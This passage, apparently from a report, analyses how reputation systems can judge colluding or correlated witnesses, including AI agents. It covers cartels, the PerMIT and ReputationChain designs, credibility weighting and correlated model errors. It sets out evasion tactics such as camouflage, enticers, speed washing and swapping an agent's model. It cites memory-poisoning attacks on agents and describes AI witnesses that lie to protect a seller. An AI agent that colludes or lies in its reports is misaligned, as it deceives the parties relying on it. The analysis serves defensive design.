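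Gunn and colleagues recommend that high-stakes decisions use an upper limit as well as a lower one, so that results that look too consistent also fail. A reputation system with such a limit would turn away sellers with perfect records, some of whom are simply excellent. The researchers acknowledge this problem, noting that a casino that ejected everyone on a winning streak would soon lose its customers.

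One of their variations helps distinguish shared error from collusion. Suppose contamination makes the test less reliable, but a pot is still more likely to test positive if it is British. Confidence falls at first, as the contamination becomes apparent, then rises again towards certainty as results accumulate. The same applies to twenty buyers who check translations with the same mediocre model. If the model catches some of the errors, a long enough run of reports will still reveal the truth. Reports from a cartel that always says "good" carry no information about quality, however many there are.

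### If only bad subjects pay for praise

So far, we have assumed that good and bad subjects are equally likely to have a cartel behind them. But a bad seller has more reason to pay for one. In the pot example, if 80% of the contaminated pots were British, a long run of positive results would leave you 80% confident that the pot was British, because contamination would be evidence of origin. Similarly, if only bad subjects hire cartels, signs of a cartel are evidence that the subject is bad.

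Suppose 5% of bad subjects hire a cartel and no good ones do. The ratio becomes 0.9^n / (0.95 × 0.3^n + 0.05), which gives 11.3 at five witnesses, 7.0 at ten and 2.4 at twenty. From the 29th unanimous report the ratio is below 1, so the praise counts against the subject. By the 50th, the odds are about 10 to 1 against. Real markets are probably somewhere in between, because good newcomers with no record may also be tempted to buy praise.

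A cartel that knows unanimous reports look suspicious only needs one member to complain about a late delivery. If you assume that cartels are always unanimous, a single "bad" report among 20 rules a cartel out, and the other 19 are worth 3^19/7, or about 166 million to 1.

You can allow for this by assuming that a cartel imitates honest reports about a good subject, with one complaint in every ten reports. The ratio then rises towards 20 as reports accumulate and never falls, whether or not good subjects hire cartels too. That is better for the cartel than the 3.3 it would get from 20 unanimous reports, and the relying party no longer has a suspicious pattern to look for. The ceiling of 20 is therefore a more dependable result than the fall beyond five witnesses, which happens only if the cartel carelessly leaves out complaints.

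### The effective number of witnesses

A common shortcut for dependent reports is to convert them into a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*r* is the correlation between two witnesses' reports about a subject of given quality. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each report has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent reports has variance v/n. If every pair of reports has correlation *r*, the average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent reports whose average would have this same variance.

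If 20 buyers check translations with similar tools and their reports have a correlation r of 0.2, they count as 20/4.8, or about 4.2, independent buyers. A hundred such buyers count as 4.8, and adding more can't raise the total above 1/r, which is 5.

You can estimate *r* reasonably well from past work when witnesses share an honest error, because that kind of error tends to persist. A checking tool that overlooks factual mistakes, for example, will overlook them in job after job. But a cartel's members can report honestly for years, with a correlation near zero, and coordinate only on a deal where collusion is profitable.

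The formula also misleads you when you know the risk exactly. With the 5% chance of a cartel that always says "good", reports about a bad subject have a correlation of about 0.10, so the formula treats 20 witnesses as 6.7 independent ones. If 6.7 independent witnesses all said "good", the ratio would be 3^6.7, or roughly 1,600 to 1, but the correct ratio is 3.3 to 1. The formula fails because an average correlation discounts every report slightly, whereas a cartel leaves most sets of reports unaffected and makes a few worthless.

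### Programs that failed together

Keeping witnesses apart might make them independent, and software engineers tested a very similar idea in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's output. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* traces the idea to hardware, where spare parts help because parts wear out independently. Design mistakes in separately written programs are not necessarily independent.

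Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with one another. The students wrote 27 programs, nine in Virginia and 18 in Irvine. Each program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To qualify, it had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

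Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

The distance between the universities made little difference. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together in 325 cases, when about two would be expected if they failed independently.

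Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can fail in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Both could happen with honest witnesses. Buyers on different continents may all miss the same mistranslated legal term because it's hard to spot.

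### The dispute over the experiment

The result angered supporters of the method, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured the quality of casual classroom programming, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

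Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the work. Their programs failed on average in 0.07% of cases, far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiment that had published a failure rate. They said that the six-language experiment had never tested for independence, and that counting identical faults was the wrong measure because a voting system fails whenever most versions fail on the same input, whatever the cause. Many of their own joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined these more closely in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

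Their best argument was a replication by a NASA-led team that included Kelly. The team collected the same kind of data on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected independence. This answers the complaint about method fairly well, although nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods on the same problem. The 27 original programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, so the original experiment doesn't show how large systems behave.

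Using separate versions still reduced failures in both experiments, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, even though nobody was paying the programmers to fail together. The reply reports that systems of three versions failed in about 0.004% of cases, roughly 17 times less often than a single program. If the versions had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that these systems would have failed about once in a million cases, an improvement of more than 600 times. In the NASA experiment, the observed improvement was about 30 times.

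Independence is also hard to prove where it matters most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A relying party's problem is milder, but to be 95% sure that cartels are behind fewer than one in 1,000 sets of reports, it would still have to check about 3,000 sets against the truth and find no cartel in any.

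People have begun to experiment with N-version programming again (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026), because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply.

### What separate groups are worth

The likelihood ratio can also help judge rules that require witnesses to differ. If ten witnesses all say "good" and there is a single 5% chance that a cartel controls all ten, their reports have a likelihood ratio of 7.6. If the ten instead form two groups of five, each with its own separate 5% chance of cartel control, each group's reports have a ratio of 11.7. Because the groups are independent, the ratios multiply to 136.

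Adding a 1% chance of a cartel that controls both groups lowers the 136 to 30. A diversity rule therefore helps to the extent that it divides witnesses into groups that one party would struggle to capture together. Dividing them by labels such as account numbers or company names may not do this.

### ReputationChain's discount for familiar partners

*ReputationChain* (Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trust score for firms in a supply chain that share a members-only blockchain. The firms deal with one another under contract, and the outcome of each deal changes their scores. Two rules are meant to stop a small group from raising its members' scores through repeated deals.

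The first rule discounts repeated deals between the same two firms. The *c*-th deal gets a weight of 1/(1 + η(c − 1)), where η sets how steep the discount is. At η = 0.8, the value used in the simulations, the first deal counts in full, the second counts 0.56 and the tenth 0.12. Twenty deals with one partner have a combined weight of 4.1. The second rule multiplies the discounted weight by the number of distinct partners divided by the total number of deals, so a firm with 20 deals and two partners gets a factor of 0.1. Both rules apply only to good outcomes. Bad outcomes always count in full, so colluders can't use the discount to reduce the weight of their own failures.

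In simulations with 100 firms, ten of them colluding, the colluders' average score rose by 0.14 under Iftekhar and colleagues' system, compared with 0.37 under a plain average. Yet 73% of the colluders still finished above the threshold for trust. The researchers say their system reduces score inflation but doesn't detect colluders.

Part of the reason is that a later step in the formula softens the discount, so a good outcome never loses more than 60% of its effect. At the simulation's average level of risk, a firm that keeps succeeding with the same partner still drifts towards a score of 0.66, just above the threshold of 0.65.

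Both rules measure differences between accounts, not who owns the accounts, what model an agent runs or where its information comes from. The system also takes in an "identity confidence" for each member, which is closer to a measure of ownership, but the group that runs the blockchain has to supply it. When one party ran ten identities and the system gave them low confidence, 98% of such identities still finished above the threshold.

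A cartel can satisfy both rules by spreading its deals among its members. If 21 firms each deal once with every other, they need 210 deals, and each firm ends up with 20 good outcomes from 20 different partners, so neither rule reduces its credit. But an honest supplier with two loyal customers loses much of the credit for its good work. The asymmetry also allows false blame, because a false bad outcome counts in full. Iftekhar and colleagues list malicious bad reports among the attacks they did not study.

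### PerMIT's pools of endorsers

The other system, from Jiang, Bai and colleagues' *PerMIT* (2026), protects a memory that many AI agents share. Its witnesses judge stored text, such as a web address or a set of instructions, rather than trading partners. A user or agent reviews an item's exact content before using it, and each approval counts as an endorsement. Once an item has *N* endorsements for a particular tool, others can use it with that tool without a review. Each identity can endorse an item only once.

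PerMIT also sorts identities into pools by certifier, organisation and deployment. The endorsers must come from at least *D* pools, and no pool can supply more than *N*/*D* of them, rounded up. If *N* is 10 and *D* is 5, each pool can supply at most two. These pools track ownership more closely than ReputationChain's accounts do, because an attacker needs certified identities in several organisations.

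Jiang and colleagues limit the chance that a harmful item gets through without anyone objecting to

(1 − q)^(N − f)

where *f* is the number of identities the attacker controls and *q* is the lowest chance that an honest reviewer catches the problem. With *N* = 10, *f* = 4 and *q* = 0.8, that is 0.2^6, or about six in 100,000. If the attacker controls ten identities, the exponent is zero and the formula gives no protection.

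The formula multiplies the reviewers' chances of missing the problem, just as the likelihood ratio multiplied the witnesses' reports. This is valid because *q* must hold for each honest reviewer even after all earlier reviewers have missed the problem. If the reviewers run the same model and that model can't recognise the problem, *q* is close to zero for all of them, and a larger *N* doesn't help.

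If somebody objects to an item, a panel votes on it. In the main configuration, the panel has 31 seats, and it takes 20 votes to clear the item or 12 to remove it. The attacker is assumed to hold at most 11 seats, too few to reach either threshold. Nobody with a recorded decision on the item can be a juror, which keeps earlier endorsers from voting twice. But every juror sees the objector's stated reason before voting, and that shared influence could sway them all. In simulations, correlated votes raised both the chance of clearing a harmful item and the chance of removing a good one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reviewers should come from diverse models and users.

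However, the pools don't record which model a reviewer runs. In each live test, with communities of up to 90 agents, a single model family did all the exploring, checking and reviewing. None of the 12 harmful items the researchers planted gained community approval. This is encouraging, but 12 attempts are too few to rule out a true success rate as high as 22%. The planted items were also direct injections of malicious content, which should be easier to recognise than a plausible falsehood.

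The endorsers all read the same text on the same kind of review screen, so pools don't add separate sources of evidence either. By contrast, 20 buyers of translations have each seen a different piece of the seller's work.

Reviewers vary even within a pool. Jiang and colleagues note that an attacker can choose who sees an item, so it can look for the most gullible reviewer in each pool. Requiring more pools forces the attacker to search more widely but doesn't improve the weakest reviewers.

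It is much harder for a single owner to get ten certified identities in five organisations than to open ten wallets. But 20 separate firms that agree to endorse one another's items meet the requirement with no extra effort, because each is a real organisation in its own pool. The formula holds only if all of those firms count towards *f*, and their certificates don't show which firms have made a deal.

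## Learning which witnesses to believe

Firms that have secretly agreed to lie for one another may reveal this through their reports. If the relying party later deals with the subjects of those reports, it can check each witness's report and stop listening to the witnesses who were wrong.

### Four jobs and three witnesses

Suppose the publisher asks the same three witnesses about every new seller. It collects their reports, buys a small job from the seller, compares each report with the result, and adjusts how much it will believe each witness next time. A simple rule for the last step gives each witness its own beta score:

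credibility = (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2)

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, uses this formula to help weight the votes of AI agents. If a witness is equally reliable about good and bad sellers, its report of "good" multiplies the odds that the seller is good by credibility / (1 − credibility), which simplifies to

ratio = (right + 1) / (wrong + 1)

A report of "bad" divides the odds by the same number. A new witness has a ratio of 1, so its first report changes nothing. After four jobs the publisher's records might look like this:

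| Job | Result | A's report and new ratio | B's report and new ratio | C's report and new ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good, 2 | good, 2 | bad, 0.5 |
| 2 | bad | bad, 3 | good, 1 | bad, 1 |
| 3 | bad | bad, 4 | good, 0.67 | bad, 1.5 |
| 4 | good | good, 5 | good, 1 | good, 2 |

Now A calls a fifth seller bad, while B and C call it good. A plain vote would favour the seller two to one. With the ratios, even odds become 1 × 2 / 5, or 0.4 to 1, a 29% chance that the seller is good. B's report has no effect because B praises everyone.

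Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, automates more of the process with actor-critic learning, in which one part of a program chooses actions and another estimates how well they work. The program learns which witnesses to ask, how much weight to give each one, and how much to rely on witnesses as a group rather than on its own experience. Designers of most earlier models had to set these weights by hand. Yu reports that the method was robust against colluding witnesses.

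A cartel could easily exploit a flaw in the simple rule. If nine sellers in ten are good, B will be right about nine of the first ten and reach a ratio of 5, although its praise carries no information. The publisher can fix this by keeping separate records for good and bad sellers, but then it has to find enough bad sellers to learn from.

False blame is harder to catch. If the publisher believes a witness's lie about a competitor, it never buys the job that would expose the lie. It gets ground truth only about the sellers it tries, unless it plants questions whose answers it already knows.

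### Honest until it pays

A good trader isn't necessarily a good witness. In *DART*, a framework for simulating attacks on trust models, Salehi-Abari and White describe a group attack that exploits the difference. Some members, called enticers, deal honestly with the victim to gain its trust, then recommend other members, who cheat it. Suppose an enticer has completed 50 good deals and no bad ones. Its beta score as a trader is 0.98, and if the publisher also used that score for the enticer's reports, each report would have a ratio of 51.

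In *On the Impact of Witness-Based Collusion in Agent Societies* (2009), the same two researchers simulated this attack. Trust models with a single score per agent were vulnerable no matter how they filtered the witnesses' reports. The researchers concluded that agents need a separate measure of trust in witnesses. The publisher's rule already includes such a measure, so an enticer's honest deals give it no influence as a witness.

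The cartel can respond with camouflage, where its members tell the truth as witnesses too, until they have something valuable to lie about. Suppose three cartel members and one honest witness each report accurately on nine $1 jobs, which gives all four a ratio of 10. A dishonest seller then bids for a $5,000 job. The three cartel members call the seller good and the honest witness calls the seller bad, so the odds are 10 × 10 × 10 / 10, or 100 to 1 in the seller's favour.

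The publisher hires the seller and loses $5,000. It then lowers each cartel member's ratio, but only from 10 to 5, so together they can still shift the odds by a factor of 125. Ten further accurate reports from each member would bring the ratios back to 10.

Schemes that forget old reports can be even more forgiving. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe a network in which AI models answer questions and rank one another's answers. One of their formulas sets a model's reputation to a moving average:

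new reputation = α × old reputation + (1 − α) × latest accuracy

If α is 0.9, a witness that has a perfect record and then starts lying in every tenth report keeps a score of at least 0.84. Salehi-Abari and White call a similar pattern in direct dealings the con-man attack. The attacker behaves well for several rounds, cheats once, then wins back the victim's trust.

AI agents could build good records quickly. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes "speed washing", in which an agent gains trust through many cheap deals, perhaps within hours, then exploits it in one valuable deal. A group of AI witnesses could similarly gain trust by reporting accurately on one-cent services, then exploit it by lying about a valuable one.

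One fix is to weight each report by the money involved. If $100 counts as one report, nine $1 jobs raise a witness's ratio only to 1.09, and the three cartel members together can barely change the odds. Lying about a $5,000 job would count as 50 errors, so the cartel would have to tell the truth about large jobs before it could profitably lie about one. But an honest witness with the same record of small jobs would also have a ratio of 1.09, so its reports would carry little weight too.

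### Paying for influence with accuracy

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The Influence Limiter*, found a way to bound the damage liars can do without identifying them. They designed the method for recommender systems, where fake raters promote a product, but it also works for predicting whether a seller will do a good job.

Witnesses report one after another, and each has a reputation *R* that starts close to zero. Suppose the publisher's prediction stands at *p*, and taking the next report at face value would move it to *q*. The publisher moves only part of the way:

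new prediction = p + min(1, R) × (q − p)

After the job, *y* is 1 if the work was good and 0 if it was bad. The witness's reputation then changes by

min(1, R) × [(p − y)² − (q − y)²]

Reputation therefore rises when the report would have reduced the squared error and falls when it would have increased it. For example, if *R* is 0.01 and a report would move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, the publisher moves the prediction only to 0.504. *R* then rises to 0.0124 if the job turns out well and falls to 0.0044 if it turns out badly.

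The squared error of a prediction can't exceed 1, so a witness never loses more reputation than it has. The squared-error curve also bends upward, which means that moving part of the way improves the prediction by at least as much as the reputation rises, or harms it by no more than the reputation falls. Over any number of jobs, then, the error a witness adds can exceed the error it removes by at most its starting reputation. For *n* fake witnesses,

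total net damage ≤ n × starting reputation

Twenty fake witnesses that each start at 0.01 can add at most 0.2 to the prediction error, less than the error of 0.25 from guessing 50% on one job. Camouflage doesn't raise this limit, because the cartel must first improve the predictions by as much as it later worsens them.

This protection also delays the influence of honest newcomers. A newcomer whose reports would each correctly move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 needs 22 reports to reach full influence. If earlier witnesses have already moved the prediction to 0.85, the newcomer needs 371. A cartel that reports first can therefore take credit for information that honest newcomers would otherwise have supplied. The publisher can cut the maximum damage a hundredfold by reducing the starting reputation to 0.0001, but the newcomer in the first case then needs 43 reports instead of 22.

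The bound grows with the number of accounts, so it still needs some limit on Sybil identities. It also treats all errors equally, regardless of how much money is at stake. A cartel could gain influence by improving predictions on a few dozen $1 jobs, then use it on the $5,000 job. Scaling each error by the value of the job would prevent this, but a newcomer that reported only on $1 jobs would then need about 96,000 correct reports to reach full influence.

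### When agreement looks suspicious

The relying party can also look for witnesses that favour one another. It can do this without knowing which reports are true, so it could in principle expose a cartel before the cartel tells a seriously harmful lie.

In the network that Larin and colleagues describe, the system records how often model *i* ranks model *j* in the top half when both take part. With ten participants, chance alone would put this share at about 0.56. The usual threshold for suspicion is 1.2 times the chance level, or 0.67. Above it, the system multiplies *j*'s weight by

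exp(−λ × (share − threshold))

where λ is typically between 10 and 20. If *i* always ranks *j* in the top half and λ is 10, *j* keeps only 3.6% of its weight.

But a model may rank another highly because the other's answers are good. Suppose *j*'s answers belong in the top half 90% of the time, and *i* ranks them there each time they do. The formula then removes 90% of *j*'s weight. As written, it also doesn't check whether *j* ranks *i* highly in return, so *i* might be able to damage an honest rival by ranking it highly.

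A careful cartel can avoid the penalty by limiting how often its members praise each other. Suppose a member's answers deserve to rank in the top half in 40% of rounds. Its partner can rank them there in another 26% of rounds without crossing the threshold, and can save those rounds for the questions that matter most.

Larin and colleagues, writing for the company behind the network, report that in simulations, an attacker with several colluding identities could not profit when λ exceeded 10. The result depended on entry tests costing much more than taking part afterwards. However, their formula for attacker revenue omits the threshold, so it penalizes colluders for mutual support that the network's rule would allow.

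Marcianò's *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures* counts two agents as colluding if their trust in each other is high and nearly equal, and everyone else has little trust in them. Marcianò warns that without the last condition, the method could flag honest agents. In an example with 12 agents, two colluding pairs trust each other at about 0.9, while three honest agents trust one another at about 0.4. The mutual-trust conditions alone would flag all seven. The three honest agents are not flagged because each receives about 1.5 units of trust from outside their group, compared with about 0.02 for each member of the colluding pairs.

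The example is tiny, and somebody has to choose the test's three thresholds. Two honest firms in a narrow trade, known only to each other, would fail the test, while enticers would pass because they have earned honest customers' trust.

### A different witness under the same name

Learning which witnesses to believe works only if a witness's past reports help predict how reliable its next one will be. People change slowly, but the owner of an AI agent can replace its model, instructions or memory between two reports without changing its name.

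Suppose an agent has been right 99 times, which gives it a ratio of 100. Its owner then installs a model that praises any seller who pays. If the publisher counts all reports equally, it has to catch 99 lies before the ratio falls back to 1. Hu and colleagues note that TRAVOS, another early trust model, also weights all past dealings equally. If the publisher instead multiplies the old totals by 0.9 after each report, seven lies are enough. But this caps even a perfect witness's ratio at 11, and old lies lose weight too.

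Hu and colleagues argue that such agents have no stable identity to which a reputation can attach, because current identity schemes identify a container, such as a wallet or a registered name, without verifying the configuration inside it. Under ERC-8004, for example, an owner can replace the software behind a wallet address and keep the feedback. The company that supplies the model may also update it without telling anybody. Outsiders can interfere too. One attack that Hu and colleagues cite planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%.

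Hu and colleagues also argue that bad ratings don't deter AI agents the way they deter people, who remember the ratings and suffer from them. A language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so a low score doesn't change them. An operator can erase the agent's external memory, or delete the agent and start an identical copy under a new name. Hu and colleagues therefore call reputation "structurally inapplicable" to such agents.

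Companies have reputations even though they, like AI agents, have no bodies or feelings. Hu and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to the people behind a company, who can lose money, jobs or their freedom. The same answer applies to an AI agent with a known operator, and Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works for today's commercial services. They expect this to fail as chains of delegation between agents grow longer and some agents come to run without an owner.

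Being able to punish witnesses matters less for judging them than for controlling them. You can correct for a thermometer that reads two degrees too high without being able to punish it, as long as you keep using the same thermometer. So the threat to credibility weighting comes from unannounced changes in the witnesses, and its seriousness depends on how often they happen. Hu and colleagues note that RepuNet, a reputation system for AI agents, succeeded in a setting with persistent identities and stable configurations. They doubt that open networks will offer either.

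Hu and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. This would catch the owner who installed the dishonest model. But if an honest agent is updated every month and the publisher can check only three of its reports between updates, its ratio never exceeds 4. They leave open how large a change must be to count. Correcting a typo in the instructions probably shouldn't erase a record, but adding a single sentence could turn an honest witness into a liar.

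### Weighted votes among forgetful agents

Johnson tries to adapt reputation to AI agents instead of abandoning it. In the proposed protocol, agents vote on which items to accept into a shared knowledge base. An agent may not remember being punished, so the system enforces each restriction itself. It also gives newcomers minimal weight, hides votes until voting closes, and tries to separate broken agents, which make random errors, from hostile ones, whose errors follow a pattern.

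This deals with forgetting but not with replacement of the agent's model. Johnson identifies an agent by a fixed access key, so an owner who swaps the model behind the key keeps the agent's record. Old evidence fades, but the score stays the same while the agent is inactive.

Each agent's weight combines its beta score with a second score, computed by spreading trust outward from agents the administrators endorse. The protocol usually has no ground truth to compare votes with, so it counts a vote as right if it agrees with the final decision. If a successful dispute later removes an item, the protocol penalises the agents that approved it.

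Johnson simulated 100 scripted agents, not real language models, over 500 rounds and 1,000 items, with 30 runs for each setting. Half the items were good, and five agents reviewed each one. Some agents were honest, while others approved everything, copied the most reputable voter, manipulated votes, or built up trust before exploiting it. In the moderate setting, 40% were honest, 10% malicious and 5% of the trust-building kind. In the harsher setting, these shares were 25%, 20% and 10%. The results show what share of the accepted items were good:

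| Method | Moderate setting | Harsher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Protocol without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Protocol without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Accept everything | 50.9% | 43.0% |

Reputation weights added 3.2 percentage points in the moderate setting and 6.9 in the harsher one. Hiding the votes helped more, but this was partly by design, since the copying agents had to see other votes to copy them. Johnson doesn't give separate results for the agents that built up trust first, so the totals don't show how well the protocol handled this camouflage. Johnson also reports penalties inconsistently, saying that no agent ever triggered a sanction but listing between 3% and 7% of honest and broken agents as sanctioned under the full protocol.

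Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings of 1,670 posts from Community Notes, the system in which users of X add context to posts. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol matched the platform's decision 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a simple majority. On notes with more than 200 ratings, the protocol matched it 95.0% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the majority. Weighting seems to help most when reports are scarce, though the platform's decisions may themselves be wrong.

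Judging witnesses by whether they agreed with the final decision is dangerous when a cartel can decide the vote. Suppose three of an item's five reviewers belong to a cartel, and all five have seven right votes and one wrong, which gives each a credibility of 0.8. If votes are weighted by the beta score alone, the cartel outvotes the honest pair by 2.4 to 1.6, and the system marks the honest pair as wrong. After ten such votes, each cartel member has a credibility of 0.9 and each honest reviewer 0.4, so the cartel wins by 2.7 to 0.8.

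Johnson acknowledges that the protocol is circular, since it can reinforce an honest majority (by weight) but can't guarantee that one will form. A successful dispute would correct the record, and the protocol brings in new reviewers to hear it. But they also decide by weighted vote, and some of them may belong to the cartel.

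## How AI agents behave as witnesses

The reviewers in Johnson's simulation were scripts, so the honest ones were honest by construction. An AI agent that buys translations runs on a language model, and its owner can't be sure what it will report. Twenty such agents might all give the translation seller false praise even if they have separate owners and nobody has paid them. There are at least three ways this could happen:

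| | What happens | Does each report contradict the witness's own evidence? | What links the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | All 20 overlook the same mistranslations | No | Similar training, or mistakes that are hard to spot |
| Tacit coordination | Each sees the others' high scores and matches them | Yes | The published scores |
| Protective lying | Each raises its score because a low one would get the seller shut down | Yes | The same threat to the seller |

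Only tacit coordination is collusion, because the witnesses adjust to one another only in that case. The remedies also differ, since a better checking tool would reduce shared error but not lying. Most of the evidence comes from exams, pricing games and staged performance reviews. Only a few experiments had agents report on somebody or rely on such reports.

### Wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used existing results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 multiple-choice questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). On average, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm they did so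 60% of the time, compared with a third at random.

Part of the excess comes from the questions rather than the models, because a wrong answer that tempts one model is likely to tempt the others. Knight and Leveson suspected a similar effect in programmers, who make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem even when they work separately.

The two percentages don't apply directly to witnesses who can only say "good" or "bad". Any two such witnesses who are both wrong about a subject must agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same subject.

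A third dataset in the study is closer to this. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well resumes fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their differences from the human rating was about 0.65. With that correlation, the formula for the effective number of witnesses gives about 1.5 for 20 raters. That figure is probably too low. If the human rater misjudged a resume, both models appear to be wrong in the same direction, which inflates the correlation. The models also all read the same resume, whereas each buyer sees a different translation.

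Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others, roughly as a buyer does when it has a model check a translation. A judge marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose, for example, that a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and a seller answers 60% correctly. In the extreme case, the seller also gets wrong every question that the judge gets wrong. The judge passes all of the seller's correct answers, or 60% of the total. On the 20% that both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so the judge passes another 12%, and the seller appears to be right 72% of the time. A relying party can correct for this only by checking some of the judge's verdicts against the truth, and Kim and colleagues recommend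 doing so separately for each pair of judge and judged.

### Does mixing model families help?

Choosing witnesses from different model families makes them less likely to agree when they are wrong, but they still agree far more often than independent witnesses would. On the Hugging Face data, when two models both answered a question wrong, their rate of agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, and a shared architecture added another 7.6. If nothing else changed, replacing a pair with the same company and architecture with a pair that shares neither would reduce agreement from about 54% to about 40%, which is still three times the chance level. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points.

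Accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm. When both were wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models did. A relying party that accepts only the best model from each company will therefore get less variety than it might expect from using different companies. It still benefits because more accurate models make fewer mistakes overall.

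Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ignored the labels and compared what the models wrote. They used repeated answers by 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity with a file compressor, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two answers compress much better together than apart, they share patterns. Tieman and Markou then shuffled each answer's bytes and measured again to subtract any similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often.

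Next, they tested whether models that wrote differently also failed differently on ten separate benchmarks. They counted how often a pair gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. From this they subtracted what they would expect by chance, given each model's error rate and how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted the other models:

excess = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

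Among the pairs that wrote most alike, the excess was 0.167. Among the pairs that wrote most differently, it was 0.086, or 48% less.

Suppose two models are each wrong 40% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 16% of the time and at least one would be wrong 64% of the time, so both would be wrong in a quarter of the cases where at least one is. If two wrong answers match half the time, the models would give the same wrong answer in 12.5% of those cases. An excess of 0.167 raises this share to 27%, and an excess of 0.086 raises it to 20%. Choosing the most dissimilar pair thus removes about half of the extra shared error.

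Models whose answers differed in meaning were a poor choice by comparison. When Tieman and Markou sorted pairs of models by this difference, the excess was nearly the same at both ends, 0.141 and 0.139.

They measured a correlation across pairs of models, but did not assemble mixed panels and count the mistakes the panels missed. The estimate had the same sign on all ten benchmarks, but on six it was too uncertain to exclude zero. They tested bare models, and suggest that a full comparison of agents should include instructions, memory and tools. Two buyers that run the same model may differ more than two runs of the bare model would, if one buyer looks up legal terms in a dictionary and the other doesn't.

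### Many copies of one model

Many buyers will probably run the same popular model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined how well a model's agreement with itself indicates that it is correct. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family difficult questions, repeating each question 50 times. Ding recorded how many of the 50 answers matched the most common one and whether that answer was correct.

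Agreement among a model's answers was a positive but weak sign of correctness, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1, answered most consistently, but its agreement was the least informative about correctness. On a set of graduate-level questions with four options, at least 80% of its answers agreed for 77% of the questions, and the majority answer to those questions was wrong 48% of the time. Twenty copies of GPT-4.1 that agreed on one of these questions would have been right about half the time, compared with odds of 3.5 billion to 1 of being right for twenty independent witnesses who agreed.

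GPT-4.1 is an older model and the questions were hard, so the 48% is weak evidence of how a current model would perform when checking a delivery date. In the study's exploratory comparison across model families, GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance in the two smaller size classes.

Copies of one model also make similar choices when there is no right answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. Anthropic expects less uniformity in real use, where agents will have different histories and not all run on Claude.

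Similar wording, a familiar test for fake accounts, is weaker evidence of a common owner when the reviewers are AI agents. If 20 human customer accounts post almost identical praise, one person probably wrote it all, but 20 AI buyers with separate owners could honestly produce nearly identical praise.

### Price floors by the third round

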